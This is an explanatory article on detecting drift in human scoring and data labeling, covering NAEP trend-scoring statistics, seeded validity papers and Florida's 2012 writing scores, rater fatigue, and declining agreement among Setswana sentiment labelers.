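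A figure like 77% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two scorers agreed in the earlier year, so NAEP compares agreement across years with agreement within the earlier year. For questions with two or three score points, NCES allows a gap of 8 percentage points and looks for a Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, above 0.7. For questions with four to six score points, it allows a gap of 10 percentage points and looks for a kappa above 0.6. The three reading questions had kappas of 0.66, 0.86 and 0.69, all above the 0.6 threshold that applied to them.

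Agreement does not show whether the new scorers are harsher or more lenient, so NAEP also tests the mean difference between the two sets of scores:

t = D / (s / √N)

D is the average of new score minus old score, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and N is the number of responses. NCES's *t statistics*, a documentation page last updated in 2009, gives the acceptable range for t as −1.5 to 1.5. With 1,000 responses and s = 0.5, an average change of 0.024 points puts t outside that range.

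When t falls outside the range, the scorers stop work until their trainer and supervisor agree on a remedy. Usually the trainer discusses more responses with them or retrains them. NCES acknowledges that in large samples this criterion rejects about 15% of differences that it should accept. That error rate seems reasonable if a false alarm causes only a short pause.

According to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* (2005), scorers have to pass a trend-scoring check before they begin on the new responses and regularly afterwards. NAEP therefore uses trend scoring mainly to hold scorers to the old standard while they work, and less to adjust their scores later.

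This sometimes fails. Donoghue and Sgammato note that a program may then have to treat the question as a different one in each year or, in the most extreme cases, drop it. NCES's *Treatment of Items in NAEP Assessments* similarly says that analysts may scale a question separately for each year if its response patterns differ markedly between years, and that they rarely delete questions.

Separate scaling gives the question a new difficulty, so harsher scoring makes the question look harder rather than the students weaker. The question still helps measure this year's students but no longer links them to earlier ones. Other questions have to provide that link, including multiple-choice questions, which need no raters. If a program used only human-scored questions and the scoring had drifted on all of them, it would have no questions left to link the years.

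Trend scoring also requires the task and the scoring rules to stay the same. NAEP has no cross-year figures for its 2011 writing test, the first that students took on a computer, or for its 2008 arts test, because the scoring procedures had changed.

### Choosing which old papers to rescore

A program rarely rescores every old paper, so it has to choose a sample. A proportional sample has the same mix of scores as the original papers. A balanced sample has equal numbers of papers from each score category, and a mixed sample combines the two methods.

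A balanced sample includes more papers with rare scores than a proportional sample of the same size. If only 2% of the original papers got the top score, a proportional sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of those papers. That is very few for checking how scorers treat excellent work, especially if students improve and more of them earn the top score.

The usual statistics can be badly wrong when analysts choose papers by their old scores. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed this for exact agreement and the t-test in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. Analysts normally apply both as if the table of old scores against new ones followed a multinomial model, in which papers are drawn at random from the whole pool and chance determines how many land in each cell.

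In trend scoring, the analysts decide in advance how many papers to sample at each old score, so only the new scores are random. Each row of the table then follows its own multinomial distribution. The probability of the whole table is the product of the row probabilities, which is why statisticians call the model product-multinomial.

An example with two scores, pass (1) and fail (0), shows how much this matters. It uses scoring rates from McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*. In the first year, 80% of papers passed. Second scorers passed 90% of the papers that had passed and failed 60% of those that had failed. The new year's scorers behave in exactly the same way, so there is no drift. Here is what happens when they rescore 1,000 old papers:

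| Sample of old papers | Pass both times | Pass, then fail | Fail, then pass | Fail both times | Exact agreement | Change in mean | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (800 passes, 200 fails) | 720 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced (500 passes, 500 fails) | 450 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 75% | +0.15 | 9.9 |
| Extra passes (900 passes, 100 fails) | 810 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 87% | −0.05 | −4.4 |

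The same scorers can look unchanged, much too lenient or too harsh, depending only on which papers are in the sample. The balanced sample fails the t-test, and it also fails NAEP's agreement check because its 75% agreement is 9 points below the first year's 84%.

The cause is regression to the mean, this time in the papers. Some of the failed papers were borderline and happened to get a harsh scorer the first time, so many of them go up when someone else scores them. Some passed papers go down for the opposite reason. In a proportional sample the two effects cancel, but a balanced sample has a larger share of failed papers than the original pool, so scores rise overall.

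A false alarm here could do damage if the supervisor acted on it. Suppose she retrains the scorers until the balanced sample shows no change in the mean. They could get there by passing 75% of the papers that had passed and 25% of those that had failed, which would make t equal 0. But on the original mix of papers they would now pass only 65%, compared with 80% before. The retraining would have caused the drift that the check was meant to prevent, and the new year's students would appear to have got worse.

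The reverse error is also possible. If scorers arrived with this harsher standard, the balanced sample would not reveal it. Even the agreement rate would be 75%, the same as for the unchanged scorers.

Scoring in this example is noisier than on most short NAEP questions. But suppose two scorers agree 95% of the time in the first year, with the same 80% pass rate and no drift. In a balanced sample of 1,000, agreement would fall only to 92%, which passes the agreement check, but t would be 5.4. If half the sample were chosen by each method, t would be 2.9, still far outside the range of ±1.5.

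This concern applies to NAEP, which uses a mixed design partly to get enough papers in rare score categories, according to Donoghue and Sgammato. NCES says it created its agreement and kappa criteria with NAEP's design in mind. That may make the agreement check more forgiving, but it doesn't remove the bias from an ordinary t-test.

Kappa and the odds ratio don't solve this problem. McClellan and colleagues found that kappa also depends on the sample. In the example, it is 0.50 for the proportional sample and 0.41 for the one with extra passes, although exact agreement is *higher* in the second. (It happens to be 0.50 in the balanced sample too.) The odds ratio does not depend on the sample and is 13.5 in all three rows. However, it measures association, not agreement, and it can stay the same when severity changes. If new scorers halved the odds of a pass among both the old passes and the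 old fails, the ratio would still be 13.5.

Donoghue and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when an automated scoring engine supplies one of the two sets of scores. It would also affect a team that relabeled equal numbers of AI responses originally labeled "safe" and "unsafe".

### Comparing papers that had the same old score

One partial fix is to reweight the table to match the original mix. In the balanced sample above, each old pass would count as 1.6 papers and each old fail as 0.4, which restores the 84% agreement and the zero change in the mean. But Donoghue and colleagues warn that reweighting corrects only the expected values. The usual significance tests may still be wrong, because a few heavily weighted papers can account for much of the uncertainty.

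A better method compares scorers only on papers with the same old score, using the first year's second scores as the baseline. For papers that first passed, the analyst compares the pass rate from this year's scorers with the rate from the first year's second scorers, then does the same for papers that first failed. The unchanged scorers match the baseline whatever the sample, passing 90% of papers that first passed and 40% of those that first failed. The harsher scorers pass 75% and 25%, so the drift is obvious.

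To get one overall test, Donoghue and Sgammato combine these differences:

E = Σ w_k d_k / √(Σ w_k² v_k)

Here d_k is the difference in average score for papers whose old score was k, v_k is the squared standard error of that difference, and w_k is the share of the original papers that got score k. For the harsher scorers, d_k is −0.15 for both groups. If the baseline is a random sample of 1,000 double-scored papers and the new sample is balanced, E is about −7.7. The ordinary t-test on the same rescored papers gave 0.

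Donoghue and Sgammato tested this in a large simulation. The ordinary t-test produced far too many false alarms with balanced samples and generally too many with mixed ones, but worked well with proportional samples. The combined test's false-alarm rate averaged about 2% with all three designs, below the conventional 5%. It detected 79% of the simulated changes on average, but did clearly worse with only 50 papers.

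The method requires somebody to score a sample of papers twice in the first year, which a program can't easily make up for later. Without those second scores, the analyst can't tell how much scores would vary even if the scorers had not changed.

### Three administrations of a multi-state test

Detecting drift doesn't show whether it changes students' results. *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) followed a multi-state testing program through three consecutive administrations, from 2016 to 2018. The study used validity papers as anchors, so it measured scorers' severity against experts' scores, whereas NAEP measures it against an earlier group of scorers.

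Palermo and colleagues modeled each score as depending on the rater, the response and the question. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short answers in English, but whether they became more or less severe on essays depended on the trait being scored.

They then applied these estimates to the students' scaled scores and got the cumulative effect of less than one point that Measurement Inc., where all three worked, reported. The full score ranges were 432 to 582 points wide, and comparing any change with them makes it look small because most students score well inside them. But even if the students' standard deviation were only a tenth of the narrowest range, or 43 points, one point would be about 2% of a standard deviation.

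### Why the effect on final scores can be small

Individual drift may barely affect final scores if human scores make up only part of a test. Also, because different raters score a student's answers, one rater's growing severity may offset another's growing leniency. Opposite changes on different essay traits can also cancel out.

Suppose a 50-point test has 40 points from machine-scored questions and 10 from four written answers, each scored by a different rater. Since last year, raters have become 0.05 points harsher per answer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the change across raters. The average student loses 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points, or 0.4% of the scale. A state average over thousands of students would barely move, even though many raters had changed by several times the average change.

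Individual students are less protected. Their losses have a standard deviation of 0.3 × √4 = 0.6 points, so if the losses are roughly normally distributed, about one student in twenty loses 1.2 points or more. A student near a pass mark could fail as a result, even if the net effect across the program is small, as it was in the 2019 study.

Drift that all raters share is also harder to average out. If every rater became 0.3 points harsher, every student would lose 1.2 points. Assigning more raters to each student would not help, and only the machine-scored questions would limit the effect.

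In tests that consist mostly of rated work, however, *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments* (2019) found that severity, centrality and erratic scoring substantially affected estimates of students' achievement and decisions about how to classify them. These effects came from differences between raters, not specifically from drift, but drift of the same size would matter for the same reason. Center for Assessment cautions that agreement statistics cannot establish the effect on total scores. To find it, a program has to calculate how the estimated rater errors change the final result, as Palermo and colleagues did.

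## Seeded validity papers and Florida's 2012 writing test

Many programs check each scorer against experts during scoring by mixing expert-scored responses, without labeling them, into the scorer's normal work. Programs call these responses validity papers, seeded papers, or seeds.

Florida relied on seeded validity papers in 2012, the year its writing scores fell sharply. Ujifusa (2012), in *Florida Writing Tests Set Off Alarms; State Board Sets New Cut Score*, reported that the share of students who scored at least 4 on the six-point scale fell from 81% to 27% in fourth grade, from 82% to 33% in eighth grade, and from 75% to 38% in tenth grade. (CBS News' *Writing Scores Dip Dramatically In Latest Round Of FCATs* gives the tenth-grade figure for 2011 as 80%.) Falls this large could mean that the scorers had become much harsher.

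The testing company Pearson scored the essays, about 190,000 in each of the three grades. The Buros Center for Testing, a consultant to the state's education department, sent observers to all three scoring sites. *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment* (Geisinger, Römhild and Chin, 2012) presents their findings. Buros was independent of Pearson but less independent of the department, which had just followed Buros's advice to have two people score every essay.

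### From selection to comparison

A validity paper starts as an ordinary student response. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) advises programs to pick responses that cover every score level and the different ways people answer. Several content experts then have to agree on each score. In Florida, Pearson's scoring directors scored the validity papers in advance and state officials approved the scores, which make up the key.

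Florida's scorers learned the same standard in three days of training, from about three example essays for each score. Trainers told them to compare a student's essay with these examples more than with the written rules. When some candidates questioned the official scores, trainers in Jacksonville told them that "the score will not change no matter what you say". To qualify, candidates had to match the experts' scores exactly on an average of 70% of the essays in two test sets.

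About one in seven essays a Florida scorer then read was a validity paper. Other programs use fewer. ETS describes one program, with an experienced, stable pool of scorers, where every 20th response is a seed. In another, which scores only once a year, every 10th is. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied English tests in 11 US states and territories, where 5% of the responses were seeds.

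### Retraining, removal and rescoring

Florida expected its scorers to match the key exactly on at least 70% of validity papers each day. Those who fell short got closer monitoring and often retraining. If a scorer's cumulative agreement fell below 60%, or if fewer than 90% of their scores were within a point of the key, the software issued a warning. A scorer who didn't recover over the next ten validity papers had to score a special set of ten essays, matching at least seven scores and missing none by more than a point. Pearson removed scorers who failed, and other people rescored all the essays those scorers had scored. Over three days in April, Pearson removed four scorers at the Jacksonville site for poor accuracy.

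Ten essays is a small sample for such a decision. A scorer who matches the experts 80% of the time in the long run will get fewer than seven right about 12% of the time, and one who matches them 55% of the time will get at least seven right about 27% of the time. The earlier warnings make it less common for an accurate scorer to fail, because accurate scorers rarely reach the final test, but they don't prevent an inaccurate scorer from passing.

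Retraining ranged from morning reviews for the whole room to paired scoring, in which a scorer and a supervisor worked through essays together. Staff said paired scoring helped the most, although the observers had no comparison group. *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (Choi and Wolfe, 2020), a study at ETS, found that extra training had a smaller effect on accuracy during live scoring than on the calibration test that scorers take beforehand. Choi and Wolfe's explanation was that the calibration test had screened out weak scorers, so those who passed were fairly accurate with or without the extra training.

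Rescoring everything, as Florida did, is needlessly expensive if a scorer was accurate for three weeks and slipped in the fourth. Rescoring only recent work costs less, but the program has to know when the problem began, and seeded papers show that only roughly. A sensible compromise is to rescore everything since the last period when the scorer's agreement was clearly acceptable. ETS also allows a program to check a sample of the scorer's work before deciding whether to replace the rest.

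Whatever the cutoff, it should apply to all affected students. In *The Quest for Consistency*, Palermo objects to the common practice of having a second person score 10–20% of responses and fixing only the disagreements in that sample. Students in the sample are scored more carefully than everyone else. Rescoring all of an inaccurate scorer's work from a given period avoids this.

Rescoring also changes what the final statistics mean. On Florida's eighth-grade test, agreement between the two scorers was below the 60% target for much of the project and reached 60% after Pearson had papers rescored. The published 60% therefore measures agreement after rescoring, and the original scorers agreed less often.

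### How many seeds it takes to notice a change

Suppose a scorer normally matches the key on a share p₀ of seeds and drops to p₁. The number of seeds needed to detect this is approximately

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a real fall of this size. For a fall from 80% to 65%, the top of the fraction is 0.658 + 0.401 = 1.059 and the bottom is 0.15, so squaring the fraction gives an n of about 50. Someone who scores 200 papers a day with 5% seeded sees ten seeds a day, so reaching 50 takes five days. The table gives the time for other falls and seeding rates, also at 200 papers a day.

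| Fall in agreement | Seeds needed | Days at 5% | Days at 10% | Days at one in seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 418 | 42 | 21 | 15 |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 11 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 80% to 65% | 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

A program that seeds 5% validity papers will detect the fall to 65% only after the scorer has scored about 950 real papers at the lower standard. A five-point fall will probably go undetected throughout a short project.

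The calculation assumes that the program uses only seeds scored after the change. A cumulative average reveals the change much more slowly. Trainers told Florida's fourth-grade scorers to expect to score about 20 essays an hour, or roughly 150 a day, which would include about 21 seeds. Suppose a scorer matches the key on 80% of her first 200 seeds, then drops to 65%. Her cumulative agreement will not fall below 70% until she has scored 400 more seeds, which takes almost four weeks, and it will never fall to the 60% that triggers a warning.

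Florida's daily standard can detect a decline sooner but produces more false alarms. With 21 seeds, a scorer whose true rate is 65% falls below 70% on about 64% of days, but a scorer with a steady true rate of 80% also falls below it on about 11% of days. In a pool of 230 such steady scorers, about 25 would be flagged each day. That is tolerable if being flagged leads to a conversation with a supervisor, but it would be a bad basis for removing anyone.

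Drift shared by the whole pool is much easier to detect, because the program can combine everyone's seeds. At 21 seeds each, 230 scorers produce about 4,800 comparisons a day. If the mix of seeds stays the same from day to day, the standard error of the daily agreement rate is about 0.6 percentage points, so a shared fall of three points would be detectable after one day.

A scorer's measured accuracy also depends on which seeds they get. In the 11-state program, Palermo analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to validity responses. The response accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy and the rater for 3%. In score points, the differences between responses had a standard deviation of about 0.18 and those between raters about 0.06. If each rater gets ten different seeds, chance differences between the seeds add variation to the raters' averages with a standard deviation of 0.18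 / √10, or about 0.06, which is as large as the true differences between raters. Programs should therefore compare raters on the same seeds or adjust for each seed's difficulty.

### Choosing the next seed adaptively

A program can also learn more from each seed by choosing it based on what earlier seeds revealed about the rater. *Essay Selection Methods for Adaptive Rater Monitoring* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2017) describes this approach. The idea comes from computerized adaptive tests, which give harder questions to people who are doing well.

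The pass/fail version of the Rasch model shows why this helps. If a rater passes an essay with probability p, the judgment provides p(1 − p) units of information about the rater's severity. The standard error of the severity estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An essay with an even chance of passing provides 0.25 units. An essay three logits better than the rater requires will pass 95% of the time and provides only about 0.045 units, since nearly all raters would pass it. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 logits takes about 45 seeds with an even chance of passing, or 250 with a 95% chance.

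A new rater's severity is unknown, so the program might start with an essay at θ = 0. If the rater fails it, the estimate of severity rises, and the next seed should be a slightly better essay. After a few rounds, most of the seeds will be close to the rater's borderline. Real essays have more than two possible scores, and the program may need to measure several characteristics of a rater at once. The D-optimal method, one of two that Wang and colleagues propose, handles this by choosing the essay that most reduces the joint uncertainty about those characteristics.

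In simulations with an artificial essay bank and one modelled on a real bank, both methods recovered the raters' characteristics with far fewer essays. The gain in live scoring is less certain. The program first needs a large bank of essays whose quality it has measured on the Rasch scale. It also has to stop reporting simple agreement rates, because raters who get harder seeds will match the key less often.

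The usual way of maintaining seeds can remove borderline essays, which are often the most informative for measuring severity. ETS describes a program that reviews a seed if fewer than 60% of scorers match its score, and may move it to the training materials if it falls too close to the line between two scores. A program that wants to use borderline essays to measure severity should treat them as essays of known quality rather than as questions with one right answer.

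### Errors that the seeds can miss

Percent agreement doesn't measure the direction of errors. Suppose a scorer matches the key on 80% of seeds and misses the rest by a point, half of them too high and half too low. Later, all her misses are too low. Her agreement is still 80%, so an alarm based on agreement won't detect the change, however many seeds she scores, even though her scores have fallen by 0.2 points on average. A test of the average signed error (her score minus the expert score) would detect it with about 29 seeds.

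The signed average can hide errors in a different way, because harsh and lenient errors cancel out. A scorer who overuses the middle of the scale can have an average error of zero, and so can a pool in which half the scorers are harsh and half are lenient. Calculating the signed average for each scorer at each score level reveals both problems.

Geisinger and colleagues point out that a program that judged scorers only by how many of their scores fell within one point of the key might keep a scorer who was always one point too high or too low. Palermo used the absolute size of the error, which also ignores direction. He found no meaningful change over time in the raters' collective accuracy, although individuals varied from day to day. The group could still have shifted from slightly lenient to slightly harsh.

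Some seeds are also easier to score than normal work. Wolfe, Song and Jiao (2016), in *Features of difficult-to-score essays*, found that length and variety of vocabulary explained 25% of the differences in how easy essays were to score. Experts agree more easily on clear cases, and programs drop seeds that cause trouble, so the remaining seeds may be unusually clear.

Florida's own figures suggest this happened in tenth grade, where scorers matched the key on 79% of validity papers. If two scorers each matched the experts on 79% of ordinary essays, and their errors were independent, both would be right on 62% of them (0.79²), so they would agree at least that often. They agreed on only 56%, which is possible only if they matched the experts on no more than about 75% of ordinary essays (√0.56 ≈ 0.75). Differences in difficulty between essays would raise the expected agreement, so they can't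 explain the gap. A scorer who drifts mainly on unclear essays could still do well on validity papers like these.

Finally, scorers may recognise the seeds. Pearson's software let scorers read notes on validity papers they had missed. These notes are useful feedback, but they also reveal that the essay was a seed and what its score should have been. At 21 seeds a day, a scorer would see about 500 in five weeks. If the bank held 200 essays, each would come up two or three times. Geisinger and colleagues raise a similar concern about candidates who failed to qualify and then took a second test made up largely of the same essays.

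Even partial recognition of the seeded papers can hide a large change. Suppose a scorer's real agreement falls from 80% to 65%, but she now recognises 30% of the seeds and gives them the official score. Her measured agreement will be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 75.5%. Detecting that fall would take over 500 seeds, compared with 50 if she recognised none.

### Why Florida's scores fell

Florida's scorers did well on their validity papers in all three grades:

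| | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with the key (target 70%) | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| Exact agreement between the two scorers | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Scored 4 or above in 2012 | 27% | 33% | 38% |
| Scored 3 or above in 2012 | 81% | 77% | 84% |

These figures limit how much of the fall could have come from scorers being harsher than their instructions. The worst case for fourth grade assumes that students wrote as well as in 2011, that 81% of essays still deserved at least a 4, and that every scoring error was a point too low. An essay worth a 4 would then pass only if both scorers gave it a 4, which would happen 62% of the time. At least 50% of students would have passed (62% of 81%), but only 27% did. Even if scorers were right on just 70% of ordinary essays, 40% of students would have passed.

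Most of the explanation must therefore lie elsewhere, and a change in the scoring rules is the obvious candidate. In May 2011 the State Board of Education approved stricter guidelines for scoring grammar, spelling, punctuation and supporting details. Ujifusa compares two sample essays that each scored a 2. The official notes say the 2011 essay's errors "do not impede communication", but describe the 2012 essay as repetitive, list-like and predictable.

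The panel that chose the example essays and validity papers applied the new criteria. Geisinger and colleagues conclude, in what they call an educated guess, that scorers then learned the stricter standard and applied it faithfully, so scores fell although students probably wrote as well as before. They largely dismiss a statewide decline in writing as implausible in a single year, and harder essay questions because earlier trials of the questions had produced typical scores. However, their observer at the eighth-grade site thought that the persuasive task was more demanding than the previous year's and had probably contributed to the lower scores.

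A second rule change also lowered the pass rate, and would have done so even if scorers had become no harsher. In 2011 most essays had one scorer, but in 2012 every essay had two, and the state averaged their scores. A student who got a 3 and a 4 received 3.5 and failed. With a single scorer, about half of these students would have got the 4 and passed. In fourth grade 21% of students scored 3.5, so averaging accounted for about 10.5 percentage points of the 54-point fall in the pass rate. It accounted for about 9.5 of the 49 points in eighth grade and about 11 of the 37 in tenth grade (or of 42, using the other figure for 2011).

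CBS News mentions that the state had also expanded the test to include more low-performing students, another cause that Geisinger and colleagues do not consider. Without a sample of 2011 essays scored under the 2012 rules, we can't say how much each cause contributed. But the evidence points to the changed rules as the main cause, with scorer drift contributing less, if anything.

The State Board responded by lowering the passing score from 4 to 3, which brought pass rates back close to 2011 levels. Geisinger and colleagues describe this as a type of equipercentile equating, in which the new cutoff passes about the same share of students as the old one did the year before. This method assumes the two years' students were equally good, so the adjusted pass rates can't show whether students had improved.

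### When the key moves

Validity papers measure how closely scorers follow a key. An essay could be worth a 4 under the 2011 key and a 3 under the 2012 key, and scorers could still match the key 79% of the time in both years. The agreement rates alone would not show the change.

Florida changed its key deliberately, but a key can also change by accident. The state sets a new essay question each year, and experts choose new examples of each score. If the experts are slightly stricter than the year before, the training, the validity papers and the scorers will be stricter too. Routine maintenance of the key can also shift it. When many scorers miss a seed, its official score may be wrong, or the whole pool of scorers may have drifted. A reviewer who has drifted in the same direction is likely to decide that the official score is wrong and change it, which would make the drift part of the key.

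A program can guard against this by checking its experts the way it checks its scorers. It can mix some papers from last year's key, without their scores, into the essays the panel scores this year. If the differences between the old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, then with 50 such papers the standard error of the average change is under 0.09, so a shift of a quarter of a point would be clear.

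The same exercise would have been useful before Florida's planned change. The education department said that the Board could not have had data on how the new scoring rules would affect results when it set the passing score at 4. But in the ten months or so between the Board's approval of the stricter guidelines and the start of scoring in March 2012, a panel could have scored a few hundred of the 2011 essays under both sets of rules and given the Board a reasonable estimate of how far the pass rate would fall.

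## Fatigue and practice among test scorers and data labelers

Validity papers can show that a scorer has changed, but the right response depends on the cause. A tired scorer needs a break, one whose standard has drifted needs retraining, and one who has only become faster with practice may need nothing.

### Shift length and breaks

The most direct evidence on fatigue comes from the TOEFL iBT, an English test that includes recorded speaking tasks. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters under four work schedules, which differed in shift length and in how long raters scored without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 recordings, including 5,446 validity responses.

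Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions were, on average, more accurate, consistent and productive. The best schedule for accuracy and consistency was a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions, so a program may be able to keep a fairly long working day if it adds breaks.

If the validity responses were split equally among the four schedules, each schedule had about 1,360. If raters agreed with the key 75% of the time, the standard error of the difference in agreement between two schedules would be about 1.7 percentage points, and somewhat larger after accounting for differences between raters. An experiment of this size can reliably detect a difference of five points or more, but not a difference of only one or two points.

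The time of day may matter too. In the 11-state program that Palermo studied, evening raters' scores were 0.012 points further from the experts' scores than daytime raters' scores were. The average error was about 0.16 points. The evening shift was shorter, at 3.75 hours against 6.5, so shift length can't explain the difference. Some evening raters may have already worked a full day elsewhere. But raters chose their own shifts, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

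Tiredness might also make raters harsher or more lenient, but studies conflict on which. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, had four raters score 28 essays of similar quality in a three-hour session. Two of the raters scored the essays in reverse, so essay order could not explain a trend. Scores were higher on the last 12 essays than on the first 16, and raters wrote fewer comments as they went on. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of clinical exams for medical students, found the opposite, with examiners scoring the same videoed performances 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw them late in the sequence than when they saw them early.

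Mahshanian and Shahnazari also describe a study by Drave (2011), in which three raters reported feeling tired over four hours but their scores showed no effect. The essay studies are tiny, so some of the disagreement among their results may be noise, but they give a program no basis for a standard correction, such as adding a fixed amount to every afternoon score. A program needs to measure whether its own raters' scores rise or fall as they tire.

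### What raters gain from practice

New raters can reach the level of experienced ones quickly. Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, gave people with little or no experience 20 training essays, with immediate feedback on the correct score. The 14 who passed an accuracy threshold then scored other essays, and their scores had a similar average, spread and reliability to those of 16 expert raters. The similar averages suggest that years of scoring had not made the experts much harsher or more lenient. (The threshold screened out weaker trainees, so the result doesn't apply to everyone who takes the training.)

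Studies that follow the same raters over time do find some improvement. Choi and Wolfe found that new raters became more accurate with experience on average, although the pattern varied between individuals. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, Davis (2016) had 20 English teachers score 100 spoken responses before training and 100 in each of three sessions afterwards. Training improved their agreement with one another and with the reference scores. With further experience, their consistency improved little, but their agreement with the reference scores kept rising.

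Palermo, by contrast, found no difference in accuracy between raters who had worked on fewer than four scoring projects and those who had worked on nine or more. These results are compatible if raters do most of their learning early in their first project, since comparing them by number of projects would then show little of its effect.

Davis (2014) notes that essay raters tend to become more consistent with themselves as they gain experience, but not necessarily more consistent with other raters. Greater self-consistency does not always mean better scoring, because a rater who settles into the wrong standard also becomes more consistent.

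*Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018) found that raters of essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, were less accurate after more days away from scoring. *Applying Cognitive Theory to the Human Essay Rating Process* (Finn, Arslan and Walsh, 2020) found the same for GRE and TOEFL essays, both on calibration sets before a session and on validity essays during it. *Simulations of Thought* (Moon, Finn and colleagues, 2018) found that the number of consecutive days worked made no difference. A program with limited time for calibration should therefore probably use it to recalibrate raters returning from a break, rather than hold daily sessions for everyone.

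### Falling agreement among Setswana labelers

Many data-labeling projects have no validity papers, so they have to look for drift in agreement rates and timestamps. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) used this approach on 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana. Three students, all native speakers, labeled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they labeled seven batches of 500, each on their own schedule.

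Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which corrects for the matches that random labeling would produce:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of pairs of labels that match, and k is the number of possible labels. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches. The overall kappa was 0.76, which is "excellent" by a common convention, so a project that reported only that number would have hidden the decline.

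The tweets don't seem to have become harder. Agreement had little to do with their length or how difficult it was to identify their language. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, which are hard to tell apart in Setswana political commentary because people often criticize indirectly.

Speed did not predict agreement either. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But the largest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after the speed had levelled off. The students also spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about. Hurrying may make labels worse, but difficult tweets take longer and also cause disagreement, so the two effects could be cancelling out. To separate them, an analyst could compare each student's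 time on a tweet with the other students' times on the same tweet.

### Long runs of the same label

The students' behavior changed most clearly in the length of their runs, or unbroken sequences of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, rising most consistently for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labeling on autopilot and suggest an alert when the average passes 1.8.

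Run length also depends on how common each label is. If labels arrive in random order, the average run is about

1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of each label. The final dataset was about 15% positive, 41% negative and 42% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.56. A mix of 10%, 30% and 60% would give 1.85, even from an attentive rater. In a batch of 500 with an unchanged mix, the standard error is only about 0.06, so chance would rarely set off the alert, but a change in the mix easily could.

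All three students labeled the same tweets, so the tweets alone can't explain why two of them changed more than the third. Those two may have started to call more tweets neutral, which would be a change in their standard rather than inattention. A project can check this by shuffling each rater's labels within a batch many times and comparing the runs of identical labels in the real and shuffled orders. If the real runs are no longer than the shuffled ones, the mix of labels explains them.

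Runs of the same choice are easier to interpret in preference labeling when software randomly decides which response appears on the left. A careful rater's runs of "left" or "right" should then average about two choices in length, whatever the quality of the responses.

### Does the time gap cause the disagreement?

Because the students worked on separate schedules, they sometimes labeled the same tweet weeks apart. Agreement was much lower on those tweets:

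| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues call the gap the strongest predictor of agreement. They recommend that all annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. Whether this would improve the labels depends on why the gap is correlated with disagreement.

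Part of the pattern repeats the decline over time, because the table pools all the batches, and the average gap was under a day in the first two and over 20 days in the seventh. But the decline can't explain the whole pattern. Agreement was about 0.92 in the first two batches, so drawing tweets from the best batches would not by itself produce 0.98 across 901 tweets.

The largest drop in the table, from 0.98 to 0.80, occurs once the gap exceeds a minute. A rater's standard is unlikely to change that much in half an hour. It seems more likely that the students labeled the 901 tweets together. At ten seconds a tweet, a student more than six tweets behind would be outside the one-minute window, so they must have worked at nearly the same pace. They couldn't see each other's labels, but they may have talked about the tweets. If they did, the 0.98 doesn't measure independent judgment, and making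 annotators work simultaneously could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Workload could explain much of the remaining drop, from 0.80 to 0.65. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of the university's first quarter, and the seventh overlapped with end-of-semester preparation. Busy students would spread their work over more days and might pay less attention to it. Some may have forgotten parts of the guidelines between sessions, as the GRE and TOEFL studies suggest. However, those studies measured the time since a rater's own last session, while the Setswana table shows the time between different raters.

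A gap between labels can also reveal drift shared by all the labelers, which would be hidden if they labeled each tweet on the same day. If all three students had become stricter during the seventh batch, a tweet that one labeled in late April and another in late May might have two different labels. A 48-hour window would remove this evidence along with the disagreement. A project that adopts the window should therefore also relabel a small fixed set of training tweets at the start of every batch, as Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend.

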